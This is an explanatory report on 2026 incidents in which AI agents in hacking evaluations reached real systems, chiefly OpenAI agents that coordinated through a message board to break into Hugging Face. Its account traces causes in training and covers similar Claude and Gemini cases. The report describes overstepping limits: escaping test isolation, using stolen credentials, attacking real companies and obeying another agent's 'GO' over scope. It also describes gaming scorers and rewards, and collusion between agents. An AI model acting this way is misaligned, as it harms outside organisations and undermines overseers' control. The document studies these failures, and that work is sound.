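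Recruiters sometimes applied pressure. An agent called KAM1196A promised to crash its target, then tried to put it off by two hours. Another agent told it to keep its word, arguing that KAM1196A was already poisoned and had nothing to lose, while the result could save hundreds of others. In its reasoning, KAM1196A said its instinct was not to throw away its remaining budget, but it decided to go ahead. The investigators did not confirm that it crashed the target.

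Not every agent agreed to such a bargain. One agent was the first to propose using the moment of submission to learn about the scorer. It prepared its own experiment but deleted it minutes before submitting, because it had decided that the risk to its task outweighed what the others would gain. On 11 July, by contrast, about a dozen agents offered to help a single volunteer, whose submission revealed part of the command that started the scorer.

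Cotra calls this behaviour "peer altruism" and lists it among five things she had been wrong about before the investigation. A commenter on her post proposes a simpler explanation, that the system is trying very hard to complete its task and that communicating or influencing the evaluator can help. This fits the agents that thought their own task was already lost, since they had little to lose by helping. It fits less well with agents that noted in their reasoning that the results would arrive after their own run ended and could only help others. Neither explanation requires a model to care about its copies, because OpenAI had trained the internal research model to collaborate, and agents may have carried that habit into a setting where nobody wanted it.

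### Why agents joined the attack

The attack spread quickly among the agents. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack started, more than 90 per cent joined it, though some may have taken part only briefly. About 700 agents joined in total.

To find out why, Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to label the reasons given by the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, from about 08:00 to 09:00 on 11 July. An agent could have several reasons.

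| Reason in the agent's transcript | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its source code, or direct access to it | 97 |
| A solution to its task, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Restarting its target program | 25 |
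| Helping other agents | 21 |

The model also chose a main reason for each agent, which was the scorer for about 60 per cent and solutions or other agents' attempts for about 30 per cent. The investigators did not have time to check the labels in detail. The sample also covers one hour, so it provides little information about the agents that began the search for a way in or those that arrived later.

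OpenAI's report instead explains the attack as an attempt to cheat by finding solutions online, although it also mentions attempts to trick the automatic grader. Cotra had assumed the same before she saw the transcripts. The two explanations overlap, because 89 of the 100 agents were also interested in solutions or past attempts, and a record of a past attempt could reveal either an answer or how the scorer had judged it. But an answer key would have been little help to agents that could already calculate their flags, and many agents were confident that their task had no legitimate solution to steal. The investigators' explanation fits the busiest phase of the attack better, while OpenAI's may better fit the beginning, when agents were asking one another for public files about the tests.

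Many agents had no clear idea of how the attack would help. JAN183411, the first to run code on Hugging Face's servers, reasoned that hidden logs might contain earlier attempts at its task, and might hold something new even if those attempts had all failed. It also noted that it had a large budget and could help others. The second PHASEONE agent hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the ExploitGym targets, but acknowledged that they were probably separate. It assigned agents to look for a connection and appeared to lose interest after they found none.

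### What agents wrote about scope and ethics

Wijk and colleagues checked between 10 and 30 transcripts and found many statements by agents that they were doing something unintended, but none in which an agent decided that hacking Hugging Face was allowed. One agent noted that the user had authorised only the target server, not Hugging Face's infrastructure. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and gave its reasons for continuing: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

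Few agents held back. One noticed that another agent was probably uploading malicious datasets. In its reasoning, it called the activity malicious and decided not to take part. Another had a key that could have restarted or deleted Hugging Face's running machines. It decided against doing either because of the ethical risk, but kept using stolen credentials to explore.

The clearest case of restraint involved a person outside the test. An agent found that it could send email from the hijacked machine on Modal, and it considered asking the owner of a private dataset for access. It first asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent dropped the idea. In its reasoning, the first agent called the vetoing agent 38148C, the name of the agent that found the Hugging Face credentials and the first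 flaw there. So an agent could object on ethical grounds to contacting a person and still take a central part in breaking into a company.

Agents almost never considered telling anyone outside the group. Investigators searched all the transcripts for agents that thought about alerting humans and found ten results, of which three to six remained after they discarded false positives. None of those agents alerted a human. One reasoned that reporting exposed credentials was not its task. Others saw no way to report, or warned the message board instead. Because the agents had no obvious way to report, their failure to do so is weaker evidence that they were unwilling. Still, none of them looked for a way, and agents in the same group spent days looking for ways around much harder obstacles.

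The transcripts show little sign that agents were trying to deceive people. Agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, usually when a check blocked their next step, but rarely about avoiding human attention. The clearest examples were harmful uploads with harmless-sounding descriptions. Agents also wrote openly in their reasoning about cheating, even though a scorer that read the whole transcript would have seen it.

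Cotra thinks the agents could easily have concealed much more if they had been trying to fool human investigators. She writes that, compared with the reward hacking known six months earlier, the incident feels more than halfway to "full-blown AI takeover". In the takeover she has in mind, agents first maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company and later draw more capable models into it. The transcripts support her claims about scale and cooperation. The rest is a forecast that depends on future agents having a lasting aim of that kind, which she says these agents were not really pursuing.

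### What each model did

About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on the internal research model and about 5 per cent on GPT-5.6 Sol, though Wijk and colleagues cannot rule out a small contribution from other models. The internal model was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it for persistence and collaboration. It was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, but nobody had built it to misbehave or simply removed its refusals. GPT-5.6 Sol was already a public product, though the July agents ran it with reduced safeguards.

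The search for transcripts containing the message board's address returned 1,074 from the internal model and 122, or about 10 per cent of the total, from GPT-5.6 Sol. If only 5 per cent of the roughly 700 attacking agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, that is about 35 agents, or three in ten of its agents that came across the board. The same calculation gives about six in ten for the internal model. These rough figures do not show that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to join the attack under the same conditions, because its agents may have had smaller budgets, different tasks or runs that ended before the attack began.

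According to OpenAI, the internal model carried out the main chain of steps in the break-in, from reading files on the servers to reaching the private code. That model's agents also found most of the routes to the internet and took over the machine on Modal.

GPT-5.6 Sol's part was smaller and often followed work by others. One of its agents confirmed that exposed Hugging Face credentials worked and used them to create a repository. Another copied a few rows from a private dataset into a public one. A third changed an existing repository that belonged to the user at Organization 1 by adding a label that pointed to a software image.

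In the most serious case, a GPT-5.6 Sol agent ran code on a second Hugging Face server. It reproduced an exploit that the internal model had found first. It is unclear from OpenAI's description whether the agent got the method from the board or worked it out again, so GPT-5.6 Sol may or may not have been able to find the exploit alone. But a released model with reduced safeguards could carry out one of the central steps of the attack, so the danger was not limited to one unusual prototype.

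### Limits of the evidence

OpenAI chose the dates that the investigation covered, and the agreement excluded several of the most important questions: how the behaviour arose in training, whether it formed part of a wider pattern, and how well the safeguards worked. The Decoder reports that, shortly before the investigation, METR had called for inquiries that would also examine whether agents would behave worse in other circumstances. To answer that, the investigators would have needed to run the internal model, which OpenAI had deactivated and locked away.

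OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published account. The investigators' private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the original wording, and the investigators had to paraphrase others. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except in the cases they point out. OpenAI had given them access voluntarily, and they knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. They disclose that this affected some of their decisions during drafting and editing, though they stand by their findings. Platformer notes that OpenAI was under no obligation to publish this much detail.

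Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the investigators' analysis, which ran to well over a thousand pages. The investigators checked samples and read many messages themselves, but they often had to rely on the model's account, even though they found serious mistakes in its work. One copy left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

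The model's summaries also tended to reflect the viewpoint of the agent they described. When an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues warn that such summaries may make the agents' motives look better, or their teamwork more impressive, than they were.

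GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, so the investigators also had to consider whether it might mislead them. They did not notice it lying but are not confident that they would have. They add that reading transcripts of agents working together to break the rules might have made the model more inclined to do the same.

These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. The evidence for the board, the assignments and the email veto consists of messages and reasoning that the investigators could quote. The counts of 700 attackers and 97 agents interested in the scorer depend on how the model classified thousands of long passages. Findings that a behavior was rare, such as agents considering alerting humans or trying to deceive them, are the most affected, because the model would also have reported few cases if it had overlooked or excused the evidence.

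One of the investigators half-seriously called the work a "slop-vestigation", according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). They could not realistically have done it by hand, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. Greenblatt told readers that he had no strong reason to think the agents helping with this investigation would try to sabotage it, but he expects that this will probably not be true of future agents.

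## What the training record shows about causes

The agents' transcripts cover a few days in July, but the internal research model had learned its behaviour earlier, in training. OpenAI searched the records of its past training and test runs for similar behaviour, and it traces the message board and the unapproved internet access back to training runs in May.

### The first notes, April to June

On 8 May, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive. It could not open the files because it had no internet access, so OpenAI had unintentionally set an impossible task. The agent kept looking for a way to finish. The shared package service was one of the few tools it could reach, and it tried to make the service contact an outside site on its behalf. The attempt failed but left a file on the service.

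Four days later, another agent needed a protein database file it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent in a different environment might have a copy, so it left a note on the package service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Its chain of thought suggests it did not expect an answer. On 13 May, other agents exploring the service found such notes and began to add their own. The shared login let them do this without exploiting a flaw.

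The same day, an agent that needed the same protein file guessed that the exercise might have come from Hugging Face. This agent had approved web access, and it searched the site for the file using a Hugging Face user's key that was already exposed online.

On 26 May, agents got further in two separate ways. Some made the package service pass their requests to the internet, partly by using information from the notes. Others, which already had approved web access, found six exposed Hugging Face keys and used them to create a repository. They also set up a small program on the company's site to relay requests to other websites, and first used it to search Google for a file they had been trying to download. This activity came from an unrelated research workload, and OpenAI has found no evidence connecting it to the July intrusion.

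An OpenAI team noticed the message board and the unapproved internet access around this time, but agents kept using both. By 17 June, they were also exchanging messages on a second copy of the package service.

None of the May tasks that OpenAI describes was a hacking exercise, yet by the end of the month agents had asked unknown agents for help, reached the internet through the package service and used other people's Hugging Face keys. ExploitGym therefore can't be the only explanation for the July incident. OpenAI attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". Its scale was new, but most of its elements had already appeared in training.

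It is less clear when the behaviour began. OpenAI's table of events lists a file that agents wrote to the package service on 20 April, more than two weeks before the spreadsheet task, but does not give the file's purpose.

### How OpenAI looked for causes

OpenAI used automated monitors to review the reasoning, actions and final answers in millions of recorded attempts. It had adjusted the monitors after the incident to better detect the behaviour seen in July, but any rate they produce still depends on what they count as a case. OpenAI names four contributing patterns: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another.

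### Tasks that agents could not solve

No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22 per cent), but these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the July message board.

Agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss a given unsolved task as one that at least one model had solved. Of the different tasks they discussed, 93 per cent came from the 198 unsolved tasks and 7 per cent from the 700 solved ones. Dividing each percentage by the number of tasks in its group gives about 0.47 for unsolved tasks and 0.01 for solved ones, a ratio of about 47. Because OpenAI rounded the 93 per cent, the true ratio could be from about 44 to 51.

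The same figures set an upper limit on how many solved tasks agents discussed. Agents can have discussed at most 198 unsolved tasks, so they discussed at most about 213 tasks in total. No more than 15 of these were solved, or about 2 per cent of the 700.

A gap this large is strong evidence that agents used the board more on harder tasks. Part of the gap may reflect time, because an agent that solves its task can submit its answer and stop, while a stuck agent keeps exploring and has longer to come across the board.

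The solved group probably contains impossible tasks too. Wijk and colleagues cite the designers' estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible, which would be between 269 and 359 tasks. At least 71 of those, and perhaps 161 or more, would then have to be among the 700 that OpenAI counts as solved. The ratio of 47 therefore compares tasks that no model had passed with tasks that at least one model had passed, by whatever method.

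Impossible tasks are hard to avoid in a benchmark of this kind. Wang and colleagues took most of the application flaws from a Google service that finds bugs by automatically feeding programs unusual inputs. A crash shows that a program has a flaw, but not that an attacker could use the flaw to take control. Some of the Linux tasks are more certain to be possible, because they come from a collection of flaws for which people have already submitted working exploits.

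In training, tasks become impossible for more ordinary reasons, such as a missing file or a broken tool. OpenAI tries to fix such tasks but says that, with so many, it is difficult to ensure that every one can be solved as intended. These faults can affect what a model learns, because when a task has no intended solution, only attempts that find a way around the problem can earn a reward.

### Rewards for probing the environment

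OpenAI found cases of this. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post on a simulated social media site and set its "updated" time to noon on 22 April 2025. The site had no option for setting that time. The agent searched its environment and found that its browser ran with full control of the machine. It used the browser to give itself the same control, then changed the time directly. The scorer checked the result and gave the agent a reward.

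In another task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It could send inputs to a hidden copy and compare the outputs with those of its own version. The agent found a flaw in this testing tool that let it reach the hidden copy directly. It asked itself whether using the copy was allowed, then reasoned: "We just need solve. Fine." It submitted the original code as its own work, and it also received a reward.

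These cases are the most direct evidence about causes in OpenAI's review. In them, agents went beyond the intended limits of a task, and training then reinforced what they had done. The cases don't show how often this happened. OpenAI says most cheating in training is much simpler, such as looking up answers on public websites or in earlier versions of a project.

OpenAI also found that this kind of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the internal research model. Agents increasingly searched for hidden files or scoring code, inspected network settings and tested the limits of their tools, especially when the tools they expected were missing or broken. OpenAI shows the increase in a chart that covers only part of one run, and gives no rates in its text.

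Rewards could explain the increase, but so could growing ability. A model usually becomes more skilled as training continues, so later versions may find weaknesses that earlier ones looked for and missed. OpenAI says only that the reinforcement "may have contributed" to what the model did in July.

### Persistence

OpenAI had trained the internal research model for persistence, and on ExploitGym its agents rarely gave up. Over time they often turned to methods that the rules did not allow. OpenAI let some agents reason for far longer than its public products allow, to find the upper limit of their ability. Agents that reasoned more were more likely to use the message board, and OpenAI reports that agents with extremely high reasoning effort drove most of the incident.

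This pattern could arise because agents become more willing to break rules the longer they are stuck, or because they have more chances to find the board the longer they work. Suppose, for illustration, that every agent had a 2 per cent chance of finding the board in each hour of work. About 4 per cent would have found it after two hours and 62 per cent after 48 hours, even if none had become more willing to cheat. OpenAI's comparison of reasoning effort with participation cannot distinguish between these explanations.

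Longer runs are risky in either case. Wijk and colleagues found that PHASEONE10841, the agent that started the main board, learned it could create folders on the package service about seven hours before it used one to ask for help. The two-hour limit in the published ExploitGym tests would have stopped the agent before it posted its first message, but OpenAI would also have learned less about what the model could achieve with more time.

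### Training to collaborate

In most training tasks, OpenAI's models do not have the official collaboration tool and are supposed to work alone. OpenAI found rare cases where the models worked together anyway by leaving messages in places they could all reach.

Contact between agents usually began when one agent wrote a note for itself or tested whether it could save a file. Another agent would find the note, realise that others were present and use the same place to contact them. In a made-up example from OpenAI, an agent hides a message in a web address, giving the answer to one test question and asking for the answer to another.

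OpenAI believes that agents learned to value cooperation in tasks where it was allowed, then also cooperated in tasks where it was not. Training reinforced the behaviour when it helped. This explanation fits the events of May, when agents began adding to a stranger's notes within a day of the first note. But it is OpenAI's interpretation, and the company does not report a comparison with a model that had never trained with the official tool.

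Across one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, while serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. If serious cases are part of the total, either there were too few of them to affect it or milder cases became less common. Either way, training made this communication more serious without making it more frequent overall, as one would expect if only messages containing a useful answer can raise an agent's score.

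Agents were also too ready to accept instructions from each other. During the July attack, one agent recognised that it was not authorised to run code on Hugging Face's systems and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as permission and continued, although the other agent had no authority to give it. An OpenAI researcher told Wijk and colleagues that training to collaborate could explain why agents treated such messages as instructions, but they could not check this because the investigation did not cover training.

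### How strong the causal case is

OpenAI has good evidence that training sometimes rewarded agents for breaking out of their limits, but weaker evidence that those rewards led to the intrusion. The trends come from the company's own training runs, which it examined after it knew what the model had done. It does not report looking for the same trends in models that behaved well, so it is hard to tell whether the trends were unusual.

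OpenAI also does not report a training run that removed one possible cause and kept the others. To test the effect of collaboration, for example, it could train two otherwise identical models, one with the official tool and one without, and give both the same impossible tasks. Researchers have run smaller experiments with impossible tasks, but not on this model, which OpenAI has restricted access to.

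GPT-5.6 Sol played a much smaller part in the attack than the internal research model. This is consistent with the internal model's training in persistence and collaboration having mattered, but the comparison is inconclusive because the two models may have worked under different conditions. Some GPT-5.6 Sol agents also joined the attack, so the training specific to the internal model was not necessary for taking part once the board existed.

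The causes probably also depended on one another. An impossible task gave an agent a reason to look elsewhere, a habit of probing helped it find a way out, persistence kept it trying, and collaboration spread what it found to hundreds of other agents. Removing any one of these causes might have prevented the attack if all four were needed, but would leave much of the danger in place if any two or three were enough. OpenAI's review can't show which is true, so there is good reason to address all four.

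### Changes to tasks and training

OpenAI began by disabling ExploitGym on 20 July, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the internal research model and models derived from it. This removed the known impossible tasks and the model most involved, but it did not change how OpenAI trains other models, which the company describes separately in its plans.

For broken or impossible tasks, OpenAI wants agents to ask for clarification or stop safely. It is expanding its use of scorers that grade how an agent worked as well as whether it finished, and that reward it for correctly recognising a broken task. This would give a stuck agent a better option than cheating, but it requires reliable information about which tasks are broken. If the scorer rewards every agent that declares a task impossible, agents may learn to give up on tasks that are hard but solvable. Deleting every unsolved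 task would avoid this, but it would also remove the hardest solvable ones, which are the most informative about a capable model.

OpenAI is using reward models, AI models that rate an agent's behaviour during training, more widely to discourage out-of-scope actions. They are meant to identify unsafe conduct and lower the reward for it, even when the agent completes its task. In the social media example, the agent would lose reward for taking control of the machine, whatever time the post showed. OpenAI is also adding tasks in which agents must stay within their permissions after they find exposed credentials, new tools or persuasive peers. It plans to add more material about unauthorised access and harm to third parties to the text that models first learn from.

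If penalties depend on what an agent writes in its reasoning, the agent might learn to leave out the incriminating part and continue the penalized behavior. Wijk and colleagues note that OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought. Penalties based on actions avoid this problem, but they only work when the scorer detects the action.

OpenAI is also building training tasks that teach agents to distrust instructions from sources without authority. This training should stop an agent from treating the "GO" message as permission. It would help less with the rest of the board, where agents shared information more often than they made requests. An agent can use a leaked key without trusting the agent that posted it, so the training also has to teach agents not to use keys and other information they should not have.

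The last change OpenAI plans is to set thresholds for interrupting training, based on how serious a behaviour is. Depending on the level, staff would contain the problem immediately, correct it during the run or correct it before the next one. In its report, OpenAI does not specify the rates that would trigger each response. The choice of measure matters as much as the number. In the run OpenAI reviewed, the trend would probably not have triggered a threshold based on the overall rate of unauthorised communication, because that rate stayed flat. It might have triggered a threshold for serious cases, provided monitors could recognise them at the time.

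OpenAI slowed training in response to the incident and its models' growing abilities. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It also delayed its largest planned run while it used smaller runs to check how models behaved and whether its safeguards worked. The largest run was still on hold on 26 August.

The changes to training are harder to assess than the pause because OpenAI's August publications do not report how much any of them reduces the behaviour. The publications describe the changes as planned, under way or already part of its next models. The large reduction that OpenAI did measure came from giving models the instructions and surrounding software used in its products, without retraining them. OpenAI measured it with a test it built to track how often agents compromise outside infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. Running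 the same test on models trained with and without each change would show which changes work.

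## Other incidents in which AI agents reached real systems

During 2026, agents running on Anthropic and Google models also broke into real companies, and OpenAI agents got into a government system and took over a public website. The Anthropic and Google incidents suggest that OpenAI's training methods were not the sole cause of the July intrusion. If they had been, other developers' models should have stayed within bounds in similar tests.

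### Hacking tests that were online by mistake

On 21 July OpenAI announced that its models were behind the Hugging Face intrusion. Two days later Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity tests for similar incidents. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. It halted all such tests on the first day and had found three incidents by the end of the second day. On 27 July it notified two of the three affected companies, neither of which had noticed the intrusion, but it could not reach the third. It published its account on 30 July.

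All three incidents happened in exercises built by Irregular, a firm that tests the hacking abilities of AI models for their developers. According to the prompts, Claude was in a simulation without internet access and had to find a flag on another machine. But Claude did have internet access, because of a misconfiguration that neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about. The prompts did not limit where Claude could look.

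Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it took about 1,800 actions against the intended target without success. It then looked elsewhere, found a real company with almost the same name, downloaded users' email addresses and deleted an account. Agents in three other runs attacked the same company. Across the four runs, the agents took credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of live data.

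Claude Mythos 5 reached more systems by publishing a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. It had read that a user at its fictional target regularly installed a certain Python package, which did not exist, so it decided to publish one under that name. It spent most of the run getting a PyPI account, and at one point looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 real systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One scanner leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to get into that company's live database.

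During a test of an unreleased Anthropic research model, the environment automatically shut down the target machine after 24 hours. The model went looking for the missing machine, scanned about 9,000 others and used well-known techniques to break into a real company's application. It stopped after it recognised that the company was real.

While collecting records for METR in August, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, in transcripts its earlier search had missed. It disclosed the case in September. Anthropic (2026) reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 lost access to its target after giving the target a network address that conflicted with another machine's. The agent tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so did not work, and seven more attempts also failed. It then found a third party's machine, gained administrator access and read one person's private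 information. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of work and found no further case as serious as these four.

OpenAI had a similar case, which Irregular reported to the company on 29 July and OpenAI made public on 4 August. The name of a fictional target again matched a real domain, and the test was again connected to the internet by mistake. The model broke into the real website through a basic flaw, then found credentials and used them to operate the site.

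*The Tireless Threat* (AI Central, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems during a test in May, and that Google disclosed the incident on 18 September. The test had the same two faults, a matching domain name and an open internet connection. Gemini guessed passwords to enter one system and used credentials from a public repository to enter the other two. Irregular ran the test in the Google case and in another case involving Meta.

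The tests in these cases came from the same supplier, so the cases are poor evidence of how often hacking tests are misconfigured. They show more about the models, because agents from at least three developers attacked real companies when a test gave them the opportunity.

### Whether the agents could have known

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model's behaviour doesn't match what its developer intends. Its prompts had wrongly told the models they were offline, and hacking exercises often include realistic details. In September it revised that judgement, and it now thinks the models behaved recklessly and interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue.

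Experiments on the transcripts contributed to the change. They showed that Mythos 5 could recognise evidence of real systems but seldom did while pursuing the flag. Anthropic showed each tool result from the run to a fresh copy of the model, without the surrounding context. The copies judged that 79 per cent of the results probably came from real systems. In its reasoning during the run, Mythos 5 had clearly said so for only about 1 per cent.

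Anthropic also reran Mythos 5 from a point just before it committed to publishing the package, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which it wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45 per cent. It avoided the original route in every rerun only when Anthropic added an outright statement that the host was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22 per cent of reruns.

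Opus 4.7 identified its target as real but assumed it had permission. When Anthropic reran the incident with a registration record showing the company had existed for years, the model still accessed the site about as often. A notice on the site forbidding access cut the share of reruns in which the model accessed it from about 69 to 23 per cent, and in most of the remaining cases the model only read data. A direct note from the operator cut the share to zero.

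Anthropic now says the research model's decision to stop, which it cited in July as a reason for cautious optimism, may have been luck. In reruns from the moment when the model recognised the real company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. The early version of Opus 4.6 raised the possibility that it was attacking an unrelated party in only 1 per cent of its written reasoning steps.

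For Opus 4.7, clear information about permission made much more difference than further evidence that the company was real. Anthropic thinks its models would probably have stayed offline if the prompts had stated which systems were in scope. A clear limit helps but may not be enough, since some of the Hugging Face agents knew they were out of scope and carried on. The effect of a limit can also fade. Mythos 5 stopped in 90 per cent of reruns when Anthropic reminded it of its scope immediately before an action, but in only 40 per cent when the reminder came three turns earlier.

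These percentages come from edited transcripts. Often, another Claude model simulated the responses of outside systems and AI graders classified the results. The percentages are more useful for comparing conditions than for predicting how often a model would attack a real company. Anthropic is also assessing its own models, and has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation.

### Agents that could not finish or quit

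In three of the four Claude cases, the agent turned to a real company after it had failed to solve its task or had lost access to the target. OpenAI similarly found that agents with unsolved tasks dominated the July message board, although the Claude agents had nobody to ask for help. Mythos 5 is the exception, and Anthropic considers it plausible but not certain that publishing a package was the intended solution to its exercise.

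To test whether a safe way to give up would have helped, Anthropic told the research model that it could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. In reruns that began when the model found its target gone, it always abandoned the task within four turns. In reruns that began later, while it was working out whether the internet was real, it abandoned the task within ten turns 40 per cent of the time. This suggests that the option works best if the agent has it before it starts looking for another target. The option also has to function, as the failed commands in the Opus 4.6 run show.

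Training can also teach a model to stop. Anthropic built some training tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, and rewarded only agents that accepted failure. In a decision it now calls a mistake, it left these tasks out of the training for the final version of Mythos 5, partly because weak evidence suggested that they made the model lazy, and employees found the version without them easier to use.

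In a later experiment, Anthropic took a version of the model from midway through training and gave it a broader set of such tasks. It compared this version with the final Mythos 5 in simulated scenarios designed to encourage a model to explain away rules and evidence. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst, the median score was 2 for the version with the extra tasks and 4 for Mythos 5. This does not show that the extra tasks would have prevented the incident, because the experiment measured biased reasoning in simulations. OpenAI's review of its own training did not include a similar comparison.

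### Government systems

On 18 June an OpenAI agent got into a statistics service of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later confirmed that the agent had accessed public and non-public files and written files to an internal server. CPO Magazine reports that the agent exploited what appeared to be a serious weakness, and that this is believed to be the first breach of a national government system by an AI agent acting independently. The published accounts give little detail about the agent's instructions. AI Central classes the case as a research task that led to a security breach, and *How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents* (Carlson, 2026) lists it among incidents that occurred during training or evaluation.

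OpenAI told the Australian government about the access on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. Accounts differ on when OpenAI found out. AI Central says the company waited three months after detecting the activity. That would put detection around 10 June, before the agent entered the Medicare service, so the figure is either approximate or refers to earlier activity, which AI Central dates to at least March. According to other reports, OpenAI learned of the access in August, 10 to 40 days before it told the government.

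Other agents tried to get data from public bodies and research sites. AI Central reports that Transluce, an independent AI oversight lab, documented attempts by OpenAI agents to extract data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the University of New Mexico's digital library and the website Data USA. CPO Magazine describes a long and varied campaign by agents against UN Trade and Development's statistics site. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI agents had probed US government sites over the summer. Probing a site is less serious than getting into it, and these reports are not evidence that the agents obtained private data from every site they tried.

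On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter on DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and had disclosed the incident by 25 September, according to the Press Trust of India. This agent got around a working restriction, whereas the agents in Irregular's tests had found the internet open.

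On 15 October, an advisory from CERT-In, India's national cybersecurity agency, made further cases public. Aryan reports in *AI agents accessed Indian systems, sensitive data without consent* that AI developers had told the agency about agents that exceeded their assigned tasks during research and evaluation. The agents used exposed credentials and excessive permissions to reach live systems at several Indian organisations, where they read business records, including personal data. None of the organisations had noticed. CERT-In also described criminal campaigns that used AI agents, but in those cases a person had chosen the victims.

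### The German wiki

The clearest other case of agents working together involved DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI agents there and reconstructed deleted pages from the edit history. CPO Magazine puts the number of posts at about 18,000. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* relays a Reuters report that the agents used the site to cheat during tests, among other things.

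The researchers published their report on 4 September. The next day OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used wikis as message boards and acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode. The wiki was open to public editing, so the agents could post there, but they had taken over the site for a purpose its owners had not agreed to.

Volunteers then looked for similar sites, and by 10 September they believed they had found agent activity on at least 14, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry class, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Most of these finds consist of a handful of posts, and many have not been independently confirmed. Most of the new sites have also not been linked to any company. The German wiki is therefore much stronger evidence than the other sites.

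### How the cases compare

The table includes the Hugging Face intrusion for comparison. It leaves out Meta's case and the smaller wiki finds because too few of their details are established. "Left open" means the test was connected to the internet by mistake.

| Case in 2026 | Models | Did agents communicate? | Boundary | Could the agent have known the target was real? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, January | One | No | Left open | Possibly; it briefly considered that the machines might be unrelated |
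| Claude Opus 4.7, disclosed July | One, in four runs | No | Left open | Yes; it recognised a real company |
| Claude Mythos 5, disclosed July | One | No | Left open | Yes; copies recognised most of the evidence |
| Anthropic research model, disclosed July | One | No | Left open | Yes; it eventually did |
| OpenAI model in Irregular's test, disclosed August | One in the described test | Not reported | Left open | Unclear; OpenAI says it mistook the site for part of the test |
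| Google Gemini, May | One | Not reported | Left open | Unclear |
| Medicare, June | Not reported; one agent | Not reported | Agent exploited a weakness in the service | Unclear |
| Other government, UN and research sites | Not reported | Not reported | Attempts; results unclear | Unclear |
| German wiki, disclosed September | Not reported | Yes | Public site, open to edits | Unclear |
| OpenAI training run, 20 September | Not reported | Not with other agents, as far as reported | Agent got past an internet filter | Unclear |
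| Indian organisations, disclosed October | Not reported | Not reported | Exposed credentials and loose permissions | Unclear |
| Hugging Face, July | Two | Yes | Agents broke out of isolation | Yes; some wrote that it was out of scope |

In all six cases marked "left open", the agent could reach the internet without defeating the test's isolation. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been offline as planned. The Hugging Face agents got out by finding new flaws. The Claude agents had no need to do this, so their incidents don't show whether they could have.

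The agents attacked their victims in more similar ways. The Claude agents exploited weak passwords and pages that required no login, Gemini guessed passwords and used leaked keys, and CERT-In describes similar weaknesses. An agent that gets online by accident can therefore do harm even if it cannot find a zero-day.

### Whether it takes a group

In each of the seven Claude runs that reached a real organisation, one agent worked alone for about 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic found no attempt by any of these agents to contact another, so preventing agents from communicating would not have stopped these intrusions.

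The Hugging Face intrusion and the German wiki incident are the only well-documented cases of agents cooperating. Both involved OpenAI agents, and only the Hugging Face case is known to have involved agents on different models. In a July test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a GPT-5.6 Sol agent reused an access token that an agent running another company's model had left in public. The contact went only one way, and OpenAI does not describe the two agents as working together.

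Agents working separately can behave so similarly that they appear to cooperate. CERT-In found that agents in separate operations had independently discovered and used the same exposed credential. In Anthropic's four Opus 4.7 runs, the agents all attacked the same real company, although each worked alone. In one run, the agent found user accounts that Anthropic suspects other AI agents had created. Copies of a model given the same task may choose the same victim because they reason in similar ways.

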